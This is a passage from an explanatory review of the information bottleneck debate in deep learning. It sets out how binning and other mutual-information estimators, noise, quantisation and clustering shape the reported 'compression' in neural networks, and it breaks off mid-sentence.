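Uncertainty about the weights and uncertainty about the input can vary independently. In the three-neuron model, for example, suppose that training leaves w anywhere between 1 and 1,000 with equal probability. The weight is then highly uncertain before training, but anyone who has the trained network can read off its w and recover X exactly from tanh(wX). If every run instead ends with w = 0, the weight is completely predictable, but the neuron outputs zero for every input and all information about X is lost.

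*Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still give the original explanation, attributing the point at which layers start to "forget" irrelevant information to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

### Relevant and irrelevant inputs

To predict well, a network has to ignore any inputs that are pure noise, which may seem to require discarding information. To examine this case, Saxe and colleagues built a task with 100 input numbers, only 30 of which affected the correct answer. A fixed linear "teacher" network produced the answers, with random weights on those 30 inputs and zero weights on the other 70. A linear "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher from random batches of five examples.

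One can calculate the information exactly for a linear network with normally distributed inputs if one assumes a fixed amount of noise in the layer's output. The researchers calculated it separately for the relevant inputs, the irrelevant inputs and all 100 together. Information about the relevant inputs rose substantially. Information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, but information about all 100 inputs together showed no compression phase.

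A single neuron's output can gain information about its inputs as a whole while losing information about one of them. Let the output be aR + bU plus noise, where R is a relevant input, U is an irrelevant one, and R, U and the noise all have variance 1. The information about both inputs together is ½log₂(1 + a² + b²), and the information about U alone is ½log₂(1 + b²/(1 + a²)). If a grows from 1 to 4 during training while b shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the total rises from 0.79 to 2.05 bits, and the information about U falls from 0.29 to 0.01 bits. Part of this fall comes from the smaller weight on U, and the rest comes from the larger contribution of R, which masks what remains of U.

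The experiment is consistent with part of the bottleneck theory's intuition, since the student did discard information that was useless for its task. But it did so while fitting the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. The information plane would not have shown this loss, because its horizontal axis measures only the total information a layer holds about the input. A layer may move steadily to the right on that axis while discarding information the task doesn't need.

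The researchers could divide the inputs into relevant and irrelevant ones only because they wrote the rule themselves. In photographs, the same pixel may matter in one image and not in another. The researchers also gave every input the same variance, but acknowledged that in real tasks the inputs that vary most may also be the most relevant.

### What a change of one part can establish

A single network that learns its task without a compression phase refutes the claim that all deep networks go through one. *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, a 2019 survey, concludes that the ReLU results show only that an explicit compression phase at the end of training is not universal, and that they do not rule out other forms of compression.

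Switching between tanh and ReLU cannot show what the horizontal axis measures, because it changes both the network and the way its outputs fill the bins. Two explanations fit the plots equally well. One is that tanh networks lose information about their inputs and ReLU networks do not. The other is that neither loses a meaningful amount, and the estimate falls whenever outputs crowd into a few bins and rises whenever they spread over more.

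A more direct test is to change the bins and leave the network alone. In one check, Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along the neuron's summed input, before tanh flattens it. This is equivalent to placing many narrow bins near −1 and 1 on the output side, where saturated outputs gather. With these bins, the same tanh network, trained in the same way, showed no compression in most of its layers. The choice of bins is arbitrary here because the network never uses them. The result favours the second account, and it also applies to the ReLU plots. In the three-neuron model, the ReLU neuron's estimated information rises because its outputs cover more bins of a fixed width, so a rising curve is no better evidence of a gain in information than a falling curve is of a loss.

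Geiger compares 20 studies that combine different activation functions, training methods and estimators. He concludes that plots across the literature can differ without contradicting one another if they come from different estimators, because the estimators measure different things even when the axis labels are the same.

In the 2018 version of their critique, Saxe and colleagues wrote that activation functions such as ReLU, which saturate on only one side, "do not compress in general". In the 2019 version, they changed this to "do not always compress" and added to the abstract that the theory's three main claims reflect the assumptions needed to obtain a finite value for the information.

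## What can be proved about the measured quantity, and how the estimator changes the answer

For a deterministic network with an activation function such as tanh, a proof gives the true value of I(X;T). The value is infinite if the inputs vary continuously, and it is the logarithm of the number of inputs if they come from a finite list of equally likely ones. Training changes neither value, except at weights that a network will practically never have. The rises and falls on the published charts must therefore come from the estimators.

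### Why the value is infinite for continuous inputs

The mutual information is infinite even in the three-neuron model. With a weight of 1 and 30 bins, the hidden neuron's binned output had an entropy of 4.88 bits. Halving the bin width adds about one bit, because the output is about equally likely to fall in either half of the original bin. The estimate is therefore about 5.9 bits with 60 bins and 14.9 bits with 30,720, and it never levels off. The true mutual information is the limit of these estimates as the bin width goes to zero.

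*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves the same result for whole networks. The proof tracks a representation's dimension, which is roughly the number of bits added each time the bin width is halved. An input of N continuous numbers has dimension N, because each number adds one bit per halving. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights, and for almost every choice of weights, the result's dimension is the smaller of the input's dimension and the number of neurons in the layer. The activation function then leaves the dimension unchanged if it stretches and squeezes distances only by limited factors, as tanh does over any bounded range. A layer's dimension is therefore at least the width of the narrowest layer up to that point, which can't be less than 1.

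I(X;T) is the uncertainty about T without X minus the uncertainty about T given X. X determines T exactly, so the uncertainty given X is zero however narrow the bins are. The uncertainty without X grows without limit as the bins narrow, so I(X;T) does too.

The theorem covers tanh, the sigmoid and leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. It doesn't cover plain ReLU, whose flat half can reduce a continuous input to a few separate values. For example, the next layer might subtract one ReLU neuron's output from another's, so that the result stays at 0 up to some point, rises steadily to 0.1 over an interval of length 0.1 and then stays there. Half of the inputs lie between 0 and 0.4 and the other half between 0.6 and 1. If the rise runs from 0.45 to 0.55, no input falls on it, so the output takes only two values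 and the information is 1 bit. Moving the rise to between 0.35 and 0.45 puts some inputs on it and makes the information infinite. Amjad and Geiger use a network of this kind to show that changing a single constant can switch the true value between finite and infinite.

### Why the value is constant for a finite list of inputs

With a finite list of inputs, such as the 4,096 in the 2017 task, a layer loses information only if it gives two of them exactly the same representation. A tanh neuron's output always rises with its summed input, so a neuron with weights w gives two inputs x and x′ the same output only if w·(x − x′) = 0. The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat slice with no volume in the space of possible weights. The 4,096 inputs form about 8.4 million pairs, and the slices for all these pairs together still have no volume, so almost every choice of weights gives each input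 a different output. The next layer then receives 4,096 distinct lists of numbers, and the same argument applies to it and to each later layer.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) shows that the quantity in the earlier plots, I(X;T), equals the input's full entropy in every layer and at every epoch for almost all weights. A layer of three neurons holds as much information about the input as a layer of twelve, because a deterministic network can store information in arbitrarily fine differences between its outputs. Saxe and colleagues had already seen this in practice, in a plot cited by Amjad and Geiger where the information stayed at the logarithm of the dataset's size throughout training.

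The proof also determines each layer's position on the vertical axis, because if every input keeps its own representation, every layer retains all 0.99 bits that the input carries about the label. In the true information plane for the 2017 network, all layers therefore stay at (12, 0.99) throughout training. Binning produces both the fitting phase and the compression phase.

ReLU networks are again an exception. If two inputs leave every neuron in a layer at zero, the layer gives the same output for both, and this can happen with a wide range of weights. ReLU networks can therefore lose information, even though Saxe and colleagues saw no compression in them. They did see compression in the tanh networks, where a real loss of information is practically impossible.

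Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a strongly saturated neuron does merge some inputs. In the usual 64-bit format, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its summed input passes about 19, and Chelombiev and colleagues found such repeated values in their own networks. But the top bin in the 2017 analysis begins at a summed input of only 1.68. Between 1.68 and 19, the bin merges outputs that the computer still stores as different numbers and passes on to the next layer.

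### The same network with different bins

Goldfeld and colleagues plotted the binned information of the 2017 network over training for several bin widths. With wide bins, the curves for the deeper layers rise and fall. As the bins shrink, the curves flatten towards ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, which equals the 12 bits in the proof (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The plots differ only in bin width, so any compression that disappears with narrower bins was not a loss of information.

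Geiger explains the effect with a drawing of a layer of two neurons. It has 512 data points from four equally common classes, and each class forms a cluster. The estimates depend on how the bin width compares with the spacing of the points:

| Bin width | Estimated I(X;T) | Estimated I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider than the gaps between clusters | About 0 bits | About 0 bits |
| Wider than a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters | About 2 bits | About 2 bits |
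| Narrower than the gaps between points | About 9 bits | About 2 bits |

The points are in the same places in all three cases. If the bins stay fixed and the points move during training, the estimate can pass through the same values. It falls from 9 bits towards 2 when each class contracts into a tight cluster. It also falls when all the outputs shrink by the same factor, because shrinking them has the same effect as widening the bins.

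The number of neurons also affects the estimate, because narrow layers have far fewer combinations of bins. The layers of the 2017 network became steadily narrower, which may be why its estimates fell from layer to layer. Geiger describes a test by Schiemer and Ye of a network whose third hidden layer had 2 neurons and whose fourth had 12. Throughout training, the estimate was higher for the fourth layer than for the third, which the data processing inequality rules out for the true mutual information.

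In wide layers, even coarse bins may be too fine to reveal compression. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST images and gave each neuron only two bins, one for each half of the tanh range. Throughout training, the binned information stayed close to ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, the maximum for the 10,000 test images. One layer had 128 neurons, which with two bins each allow about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, so two images rarely share one.

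### What an exact measurement would still leave out

Most classification tasks give each input exactly one correct label, which creates another problem even when a network's information is finite and its true values are known. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that the curve of best possible trade-offs between compressing the input and keeping label information does not bend gradually on these tasks. It rises at 45 degrees until the summary contains all the label information, then runs flat.

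This happened in the photograph example, where the best summary jumped from nothing to a full split between cats and dogs as β, the weight on prediction, passed 1. No value of β made an intermediate summary uniquely best. Kolchinsky and colleagues saw similar jumps when they trained a network on MNIST with the bottleneck objective. As they varied β, the representations were either uncompressed, grouped into one cluster per digit, or collapsed into a single cluster. They could recover the intermediate solutions by squaring the I(X;T) term in the objective.

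Those intermediate solutions were not especially meaningful. One put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the other eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same settings grouped the digits differently. A trivial summary can reach any point on the sloping part of the curve. A device that reports "cat" or "dog" correctly half the time and otherwise returns a blank sits at (0.5, 0.5), which is optimal, although it captures nothing about which animals look alike. A layer's closeness to the theoretical limit, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby offered as evidence for their theory, therefore doesn't show that its representation is useful.

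Kolchinsky and colleagues also found a conflict with the 2017 picture, in which deeper layers give up some label information for more compression. If a network classifies every example correctly, its last layer must contain all the label information. By the data processing inequality, every earlier layer must contain it too, so the layers can differ in compression but not in label information. This result doesn't apply exactly to the 2017 task, whose labels were noisy by design. But the noise was slight, and Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that their conclusions hold approximately when labels are nearly deterministic. They made no claim about whether stochastic gradient descent favours compression.

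Sample size also limits how much mutual information a method can certify. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a limit for any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Such a method will almost never return more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 10,000 samples, the limit is about 23 nats, or 34 bits. To certify 100 nats, a researcher would need about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

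The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, N draws will probably contain no repeats, so the sample looks much the same whether the variable has a few times N² values or infinitely many. A guaranteed lower bound has to hold in the smaller case too, so it can't exceed the logarithm of a few times N².

This ceiling did not affect the 2017 experiment, which used all 4,096 possible inputs, but it matters for photographs. It applies only to guarantees that make no assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator without a guarantee, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another, and they report realistic values from it. Researchers can test such estimators on artificial data whose mutual information is known, and *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) describes datasets where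 it can be set in advance. For a deterministic network, the correct value is already known, and plotting it would give a blank chart.

### Where each estimator gets its scale

Every estimator has to treat some different outputs as the same, or nearly the same, to get a finite number that changes during training. Estimators differ in which outputs they treat this way.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What sets the scale |
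|---|---|---|
| Fixed bins | Each neuron's output for each input | The bin width |
| Adaptive bins | The same | The number of bins, with edges that move with the outputs |
| Hashing | Pairs of inputs and outputs | The width of the hash cells |
| Kernel density | Distances between all pairs of outputs | The variance of the imaginary noise |
| Nearest neighbours | Distances from each output to the closest others | The number of neighbours and the measure of distance |
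| Neural and variational | Pairs of inputs and outputs, and a second network to train on them | The power of the second network and any added noise |
| Matrix-based kernels | Similarities between all pairs of outputs | The kernel width |
| Replica method | The network's weights and the distribution of the inputs | The variance of the assumed noise |

**Adaptive bins.** Chelombiev and colleagues objected to the single range of bins that Saxe and colleagues had used for their ReLU networks. The largest outputs differed by up to a factor of 100 between layers and epochs, so a range wide enough for all layers and epochs put most of some layers' outputs into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead set the bin edges separately for each layer and epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct output values.

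The experiments used the 2017 data and a network of the same shape, and changed only the random starting weights between runs. In some ReLU networks, the hidden layers first compressed and then gained information. In others they only gained information, and in the rest they did neither. These changes mostly cancelled out when averaged over 50 networks. Tanh networks compressed most strongly, but networks with some activation functions that have no upper limit also compressed to a lesser degree.

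The ReLU networks did compress consistently under weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. The compression came late in training, and a stronger penalty moved all the layers towards a single point on the information plane. Test accuracy kept improving in these networks. Across individual ReLU networks, however, accuracy correlated significantly with compression in the output layer but not in the hidden layers.

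With adaptive bin edges, uniform shrinking of a layer's outputs can't lower the estimate. If every output halves, the edges halve too and the estimate stays the same, as true mutual information would. But the bin widths change from one epoch to the next, which is why Geiger finds the results particularly hard to interpret. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledged that they had not derived their methods rigorously.

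*Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs* (Noshad, Zeng and Hero, 2018) introduced a faster estimator, based on hashing, into the dispute. The estimator rounds each number down to a multiple of a chosen width, assigns the resulting cells at random to a limited set of buckets, and counts how often each input bucket occurs together with each output bucket. It then combines the results from several widths so that their main errors cancel.

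Noshad and colleagues applied their estimator to an MNIST network the same size as the one in which Saxe and colleagues had found no compression with ReLU. In results averaged over 20 runs, every hidden layer showed some compression with both tanh and ReLU. Noshad and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the earlier kernel density estimates, which they said were inaccurate, with an upper bound sometimes twice the lower bound.

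Noshad and colleagues' proof that their estimator converges to the right value doesn't cover deterministic networks with continuous inputs. The proof assumes a limit on how strongly the two variables can depend on each other, which implies that the true information is finite, and these networks violate that assumption. In their tests on artificial data, the estimates also converged more slowly as the noise between the two variables became weaker, and a deterministic network has no noise. The comparison with Saxe and colleagues is also confounded, because Noshad and colleagues trained their networks with Adam instead of ordinary gradient descent.

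For two inputs, the kernel density formula depends only on the distance between their outputs and the noise variance σ². With σ² = 0.1, the value Saxe and colleagues used, the formula gives 0.99 bits for outputs that are 1 apart and only 0.04 bits for outputs that are 0.1 apart. With σ² = 0.001, it gives 0.99 bits for both pairs. If training moves the outputs from 1 apart to 0.1 apart, the researcher's choice of σ² therefore determines whether the estimate shows compression. Chelombiev and colleagues scaled the noise to the largest output in each layer and epoch, and the resulting plots closely resembled those from their adaptive bins.

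Estimates of label information are easier to check, because a network's accuracy sets a lower bound on the true value. Geiger cites an MNIST network for which Fang, Wang and Yamaguchi reported 96.93% accuracy and a kernel density estimate of about 1 bit in the last layer. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that a network with this accuracy must hold at least about 3 of the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about three, perhaps because the noise variance was too large.

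Saxe and colleagues also found their usual contrast between tanh and ReLU with a nearest-neighbour estimator. Geiger reports that Kirsch and colleagues applied this method to a much larger image network with added noise. They found a separate compression phase when they mildly penalised representations that were large or spread out within a class, but the phase seemed to be absent without the penalty. This result links the measured compression directly to the geometry that the penalty encourages.

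**Neural and variational estimators.** These methods train a second network on the first network's representations. In MINE (mutual information neural estimation), the second network learns to distinguish real pairs of inputs and representations from shuffled ones. In variational methods, it learns to reconstruct the input or predict the label from the representation. The better the second network does, the higher the estimate, so a low value can mean either that the representation lacks the information or that the second network failed to find it.

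Geiger compares three studies of this type, which disagree on whether, when and in which layers compression occurs. Jónsson and colleagues used MINE on a large image network and saw compression in the deep layers from the first epoch, but little in the early layers. Darlow and Storkey used an image generator on a different network and saw compression at the end of training, more strongly in the early layers. Elad and colleagues used MINE with added noise on a smaller network and saw compression only when they applied weight decay. Darlow and Storkey described their estimate as a measure of usable information, meaning what the generator could recover.

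McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the original proof that the number of samples MINE needs grows only moderately with the accuracy required. The proof applied a standard inequality to the wrong quantity. With the type of bound MINE relies on, the highest value that N samples can support with confidence is about ln N, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 images. Many layers already have this value when N is the size of the dataset.

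Matrix-based kernel methods compute an entropy without estimating probability densities. The researcher fills a table with the similarity between every pair of outputs, measured by a kernel, a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The researcher then computes the entropy from the table's eigenvalues. If N outputs are all far apart compared with the kernel width, the entropy is log N. If they form ten tight, well-separated clusters of equal size, it is log 10.

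Geiger reports that Yu and colleagues, using this method, found no compression in an image network with sigmoid neurons, although these saturate at both ends. They chose the kernel width by a rule of thumb that other researchers later criticised because its results depend on the number of neurons in the layer. Wickstrøm and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy*, let the width adjust to the data. They found compression in a small fully connected network, whether it used tanh or ReLU, and in the deeper layers of a large image network. In a smaller convolutional network, only the output layer compressed.

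### An estimate from the weights

The replica method, a technique from statistical physics, is the only one of these estimators that doesn't rely on a sample of outputs. In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (2018), Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues used it to derive a formula that computes the entropy of each layer from the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs. They expect the formula to be exact for very wide layers with suitably random weights, and they proved this for networks with two layers. Training would normally destroy this randomness, so they trained only a small part of each weight matrix, the strengths with which the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

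The formula still requires a choice of noise level. Gabrié and colleagues assumed noise with a variance of 0.00001, added just before the activation function, a choice they called "somewhat arbitrary". The networks were trained without this noise.

They first used the formula to check other estimators on untrained networks with layers of 1,000 neurons. The kernel density and nearest-neighbour methods followed the right trend in linear networks and in networks with hardtanh, a version of tanh made of straight lines, but consistently overestimated the entropy. With ReLU, these methods did not account for the flat half of the curve, and their estimates rose about twice as fast as they should have. The same experiment supported the saturation account without binning the activations. As the random weights grew, the entropy of the hardtanh layers peaked and then fell, while that of the ReLU and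 linear layers only rose.

The effect of saturation on the estimate depends on where the noise is added. The kernel density method adds it after the activation function, when saturation has already squeezed the outputs together. In a tanh network, adding the same noise before the function removes this effect, because tanh is invertible and so leaves the mutual information unchanged, however saturated the neuron is. This does not hold for hardtanh, which is flat beyond −1 and 1 and erases both the signal and the noise there.

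Gabrié and colleagues then trained two larger networks, one with ReLU and one with hardtanh, on artificial data in which each input had 500 correlated numbers. Both networks classified about 99% of new examples correctly, and in both, the information about the input fell in every hidden layer, sometimes after a short initial rise. This was the clearest case so far of compression with ReLU. But when they trained a linear network on a different task and measured it in the same way, the information rose throughout and the network still generalised well. They found neither stronger compression in deeper layers nor a clear link between compression and generalisation.

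Because the training was restricted, it is hard to say how far these results apply to ordinary networks. They do rule out one simple explanation of the dispute, that the activation function alone determines whether the estimate falls.

### Twenty studies side by side

Geiger tabulates 20 studies that traced information planes for classifiers. Six found compression, nine had mixed results and five found none. The six include the 2017 study, and between them they used bins, hashing, nearest neighbours and trained networks. Variational methods were used both in studies that found compression and in studies that didn't. Because the studies also differ in their data, network designs and training methods, we can't tell from the counts which of these differences matters most.

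*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, by the first author of the 2017 paper, gives a more favourable account. It lists several later studies that found compression, including Noshad and colleagues', and acknowledges that bin size strongly influences I(X;T). It also credits the study by Goldfeld and colleagues, which linked compression to clustering, with finding compression in ReLU networks. That study's appendix, however, reports "almost no compression" for the ReLU version of the 2017 network.

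Geiger explains the pattern by the geometry of a layer's outputs. They can crowd together by shrinking as a whole, as they tend to under weight decay, or by gathering into clusters, as they do when tanh neurons saturate. Measuring at a fixed scale detects both effects, while measuring at a scale that adjusts to the size of the outputs detects only clustering, so measuring the same network both ways can help to separate them.

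This explanation fits the methods that use bins, distances or similarities. It fits less well for estimators that rely on a second network, unless the researcher adds noise of a fixed size. Geiger considers the connection to geometry unclear for estimates based on an image generator.

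## Experiments on networks where the information is finite

Several teams responded to the proof that I(X;T) is infinite or constant in an ordinary network by adding noise to the neurons or rounding their outputs during training. A layer in such a network can lose information about its input, and the teams measured whether it did. Many of these networks compressed their inputs, but some did not. Compression often began early in training instead of forming a separate late phase. In networks with noise of a fixed strength, I(X;T) fell when the representations of similar inputs moved closer together.

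### Adding noise to every neuron

Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron each time the network processed an input:

Tₖ = σ(WₖTₖ₋₁ + bₖ) + Zₖ.

Here Zₖ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation β, drawn afresh for each neuron. Later layers can't reliably detect differences much smaller than β, so a layer can no longer store information in arbitrarily fine differences. I(X;T) becomes finite and changes with the weights. Kernel density estimation also adds noise, but only in the calculation, whereas here the network trains with it.

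The researchers trained convolutional networks on the MNIST digits eight times at each of several noise levels to check that noisy networks still resemble ordinary ones. They switched the noise off before testing.

| Noise during training (β) | Average errors on 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 |

Noise of up to 0.1 hardly affected the error count. At low noise levels, the representations resembled those of a noiseless network trained from the same starting weights, though less closely in the middle layers.

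The estimator calculates the information as the entropy of T over all inputs minus the average entropy of T when the input is fixed and only the noise varies. To estimate the first entropy, the researchers ran many inputs through the network, recorded the layer's outputs before adding that layer's noise, and placed a bell curve of width β on each output. The average of these curves approximates the distribution of T, and they estimated its entropy by random sampling. For the second, they ran the same input through the network many times with fresh noise and repeated the calculation.

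This method needs many samples. Its worst-case error shrinks as 1/√n with n samples but grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer, and Goldfeld and colleagues cite a proof that no estimator can avoid exponential growth. They would have needed 4 × 10⁹ samples to guarantee an error below 0.8 nats, about a tenth of the vertical range of their plots. They used 4 × 10⁶, after checking that more samples did not change the results. With a thousandth of the samples, the guaranteed bound on the error is about 32 times larger, or 25 nats, which is more than the 8.3 nats in the input. Confidence in the curves' accuracy therefore depends on the stability check, and the researchers acknowledge that stable estimates can still be biased.

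For noise of about 0.1, they calculated that the method needs at least 2^(0.99d) samples to avoid bias in the worst case for a layer of d neurons. That is about 3,800 samples for 12 neurons and 10³⁸ for 128. The method was therefore practical for the small 2017 network, but not for a wide layer in the MNIST network.

### How merging points lose information

Goldfeld and colleagues used a single tanh neuron with noise level β = 0.01 to show what makes the information fall. The neuron received one of four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 labelled −1, and 3 labelled 1. Training increased the weight w from zero and set the bias to about −2.3w, which placed the steep part of the tanh curve between the two classes.

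The approximate information follows from the positions of the four outputs:

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3, before noise | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 0.8 |

At w = 0.3 the outputs are far apart compared with the noise, so an observer can identify all four inputs. At w = 1 the outputs for −3 and −1 differ by only 0.003, which is too little to detect through the noise. At w = 3 the output for 1 has merged with them too, so an observer can distinguish only the two classes. In the experiment, the information dropped around epoch 1,000, when the first two outputs merged, and again around epoch 10,000, when the third merged with them.

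The noise is part of the output, so no later layer can undo the merger. The information is therefore actually lost, whereas in the three-neuron model of Saxe and colleagues only the binned estimate fell.

The size of the noise still affects the shape of the curve. If β is large enough to hide the differences between the three inputs labelled −1 from the start, their convergence does not reduce I(X;T). I(X;T) then rises as the two classes move apart and never falls. The researchers saw a similar effect in the 2017 network when they raised the noise. Its neurons saturated and its representations clustered, but the information fell very little.

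### Clustering in the 2017 network

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the 2017 tanh network with noise of β = 0.005, and it reached 97% test accuracy. In a three-neuron layer near the output, the information first rose as the representations spread out. It began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations started to cluster, and fell further as saturation pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of the three neurons' possible outputs.

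The clusters consisted mostly of inputs from the same class. From the third layer onwards, the distances between representations of the same class shrank relative to the distances between classes during training. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that this geometric clustering caused the compression.

They tested this explanation by making it harder for neurons to saturate. After each training step, they adjusted every weight matrix slightly:

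W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W,

where I is the identity matrix and α was 0.00005. The adjustment pulls the matrix towards being orthonormal, meaning that its rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Rows of length 1 limit how far a neuron's summed input can go. With three inputs between −1 and 1, for example, it can't exceed √3 ≈ 1.7 before the network adds the constant and any noise.

With this constraint, most neurons did not saturate and no tight clusters formed. Compression disappeared, apart from small fluctuations early in training. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

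This is better evidence for the clustering explanation than two curves that rise and fall together, because the researchers changed the geometry and the information changed with it. It also shows that a network can learn this task without compressing. A difference of one percentage point is too small to show that compression is harmful. The test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 in the unconstrained network, while two of its layers were compressing, but not in the constrained one. However, the constraint also limits how much the weights grow, which can affect the test loss in other ways, for instance by making the network less confident in its mistakes.

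### Compression without saturation

Clusters can also form without saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues removed the activation functions from the 2017 network, which made it purely linear, and used noise of β = 0.01. Its information still fell during training because the layers projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions, where several clusters formed. This network reached only 89% accuracy. Saxe and colleagues had found no overall compression in their linear networks, so linear networks evidently differ in whether they compress.

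Another example used leaky ReLU, which in this case multiplied negative inputs by 0.1. Two neurons in sequence learned to give one answer for the inputs 1 to 4 and another for 5 to 8. Training moved the inputs from 5 to 8 onto the shallow side of the curve, which squeezed their outputs together until the noise made them hard to tell apart, and the information in the first neuron fell. The researchers chose the starting weights to make the effect easy to see, so the example shows that a network can compress without saturating, but not how often this happens.

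The ReLU version of the 2017 network compressed very little, which Goldfeld and colleagues attribute to two effects that roughly cancelled out. Some inputs gathered at an output of zero, which lowered the information, while others spread further and further along the positive side, which raised it.

### Clusters in networks without noise

Goldfeld and colleagues also computed a binned entropy for each noisy network, with bins ten times as wide as β. Its values differed from I(X;T), but the two rose and fell together. They concluded that the binned plots from 2017 and 2018 had tracked clustering, although those networks had no noise.

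They then looked for clusters in an MNIST network that ran without noise. Binning whole layers had shown no compression in this network, but when they binned one neuron at a time, the entropy of a neuron in the first fully connected layer fell by an average of at least 0.002 nats per epoch, or about 0.25 nats over 128 epochs, for every bin width they tried.

Distances between pairs of images gave more direct evidence. In the two fully connected layers, images of the same digit were clearly closer together than images of different digits after a single epoch. The two convolutional layers hardly separated the digits. Measuring these distances requires neither noise nor an estimate of mutual information, so they are good evidence that ordinary networks cluster their inputs by class. However, clusters that appear within one epoch do not fit the 2017 account, in which compression takes up most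 of training.

### Rounding inside the network

Lorenzen and colleagues made the information finite by rounding each neuron's output to one of a limited number of values. This technique, called quantisation, is also used to run networks on phones and other small devices. With 8 bits there are 2⁸ = 256 values, spaced evenly between the layer's smallest and largest outputs. During training, each layer rounded its outputs and passed only the rounded numbers to the next layer. The gradient calculations used full precision.

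Rounding the outputs allows an exact calculation for the 2017 task. The arithmetic is the same as for bins, with rounded outputs in place of binned ones. Two input patterns with the same rounded outputs are identical to every later layer, whereas bins merge outputs that remain distinct within the network.

They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks for 8,000 epochs and averaged the results. The output layer went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase with both activation functions. The hidden layers differed:

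- In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer compressed, after a fitting phase that a smaller compression had interrupted. The earlier layers kept almost all the information throughout.
- In the ReLU networks, the hidden layers showed a fitting phase but no compression. The information in the last one even rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

The team also varied the precision. With 32 bits, almost no information was lost between layers. With 4 bits, or 16 values per neuron, more of the tanh layers separated on the chart, and the plots looked much like those from 2017. The networks also became less accurate, and Lorenzen and colleagues inferred that coarse bins erase distinctions that the network needs.

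They concluded that the 2017 results "were not artifacts of binning". This seems to contradict Goldfeld and colleagues, who hold that the fluctuations in the original plots could not have been changes in mutual information, but the two teams studied different networks. An 8-bit network can lose information, and did so in its last layers. The 2017 network computed with much finer precision, and the 32-bit results suggest that it lost almost no information. The new experiment shows that the pattern in the plots reflects real behaviour in the tanh network, which leads to a loss of information once the network has to round its outputs. It does not show that the original network lost the bits that its plots indicated. It also found less compression than the 2017 study reported, since only one hidden layer of the tanh network compressed.

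On MNIST, the team trained a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 neurons to 2. Small compression phases appeared around epoch 1,500, so quantised ReLU networks can compress in some settings. This network reached only about 90% accuracy. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95% in most cases, but the information in nearly all their layers stayed at its maximum, even with 8-bit rounding.

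Nothnagel and Geiger consider these estimates unreliable. A layer of eight neurons with 8 bits each has about 10¹⁹ possible combinations of values, and they calculate that a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. This objection applies to MNIST, whose images are a sample of the digits people might write. It doesn't apply to the 2017 task, where the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs, so the calculation involves no sampling.

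### Neurons with only two outputs

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) studied networks whose weights and hidden outputs were rounded to a single bit, either −1 or +1. On the 2017 task, these networks started with little information about the input and showed no separate compression phase. On MNIST, they compressed from the start, while they were still learning the labels. Raj and colleagues suggested that a network with so little capacity has to find compact representations immediately.

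The experiments also tracked the average and variability of the gradients. On the 2017 task, the two stayed on the same scale throughout training, and on MNIST they declined together. Neither pattern matches the change from drift to diffusion that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as the cause of compression.

Even a binary layer can have too many neurons for its entropy to be estimated reliably from the available samples. Three of the MNIST layers had 20 neurons, which allow about a million output patterns, far more than the number of images. Nothnagel and Geiger demonstrated the problem with random bit strings of known entropy. With 1,000 samples, the estimates became too low at about eight bits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, however long the strings were. They calculated that roughly 800 samples are enough for a layer of up to seven binary neurons, and 10,000 for up to ten.

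Working mostly within these limits, they trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 combinations of task, design and weight decay. The tasks were the 2017 patterns, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). The fully connected hidden layers had binary outputs but full-precision weights. On the 2017 task, a few of the measured layers had eight or ten neurons, more than the recommended limit.

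They summarised each layer with a compression factor:

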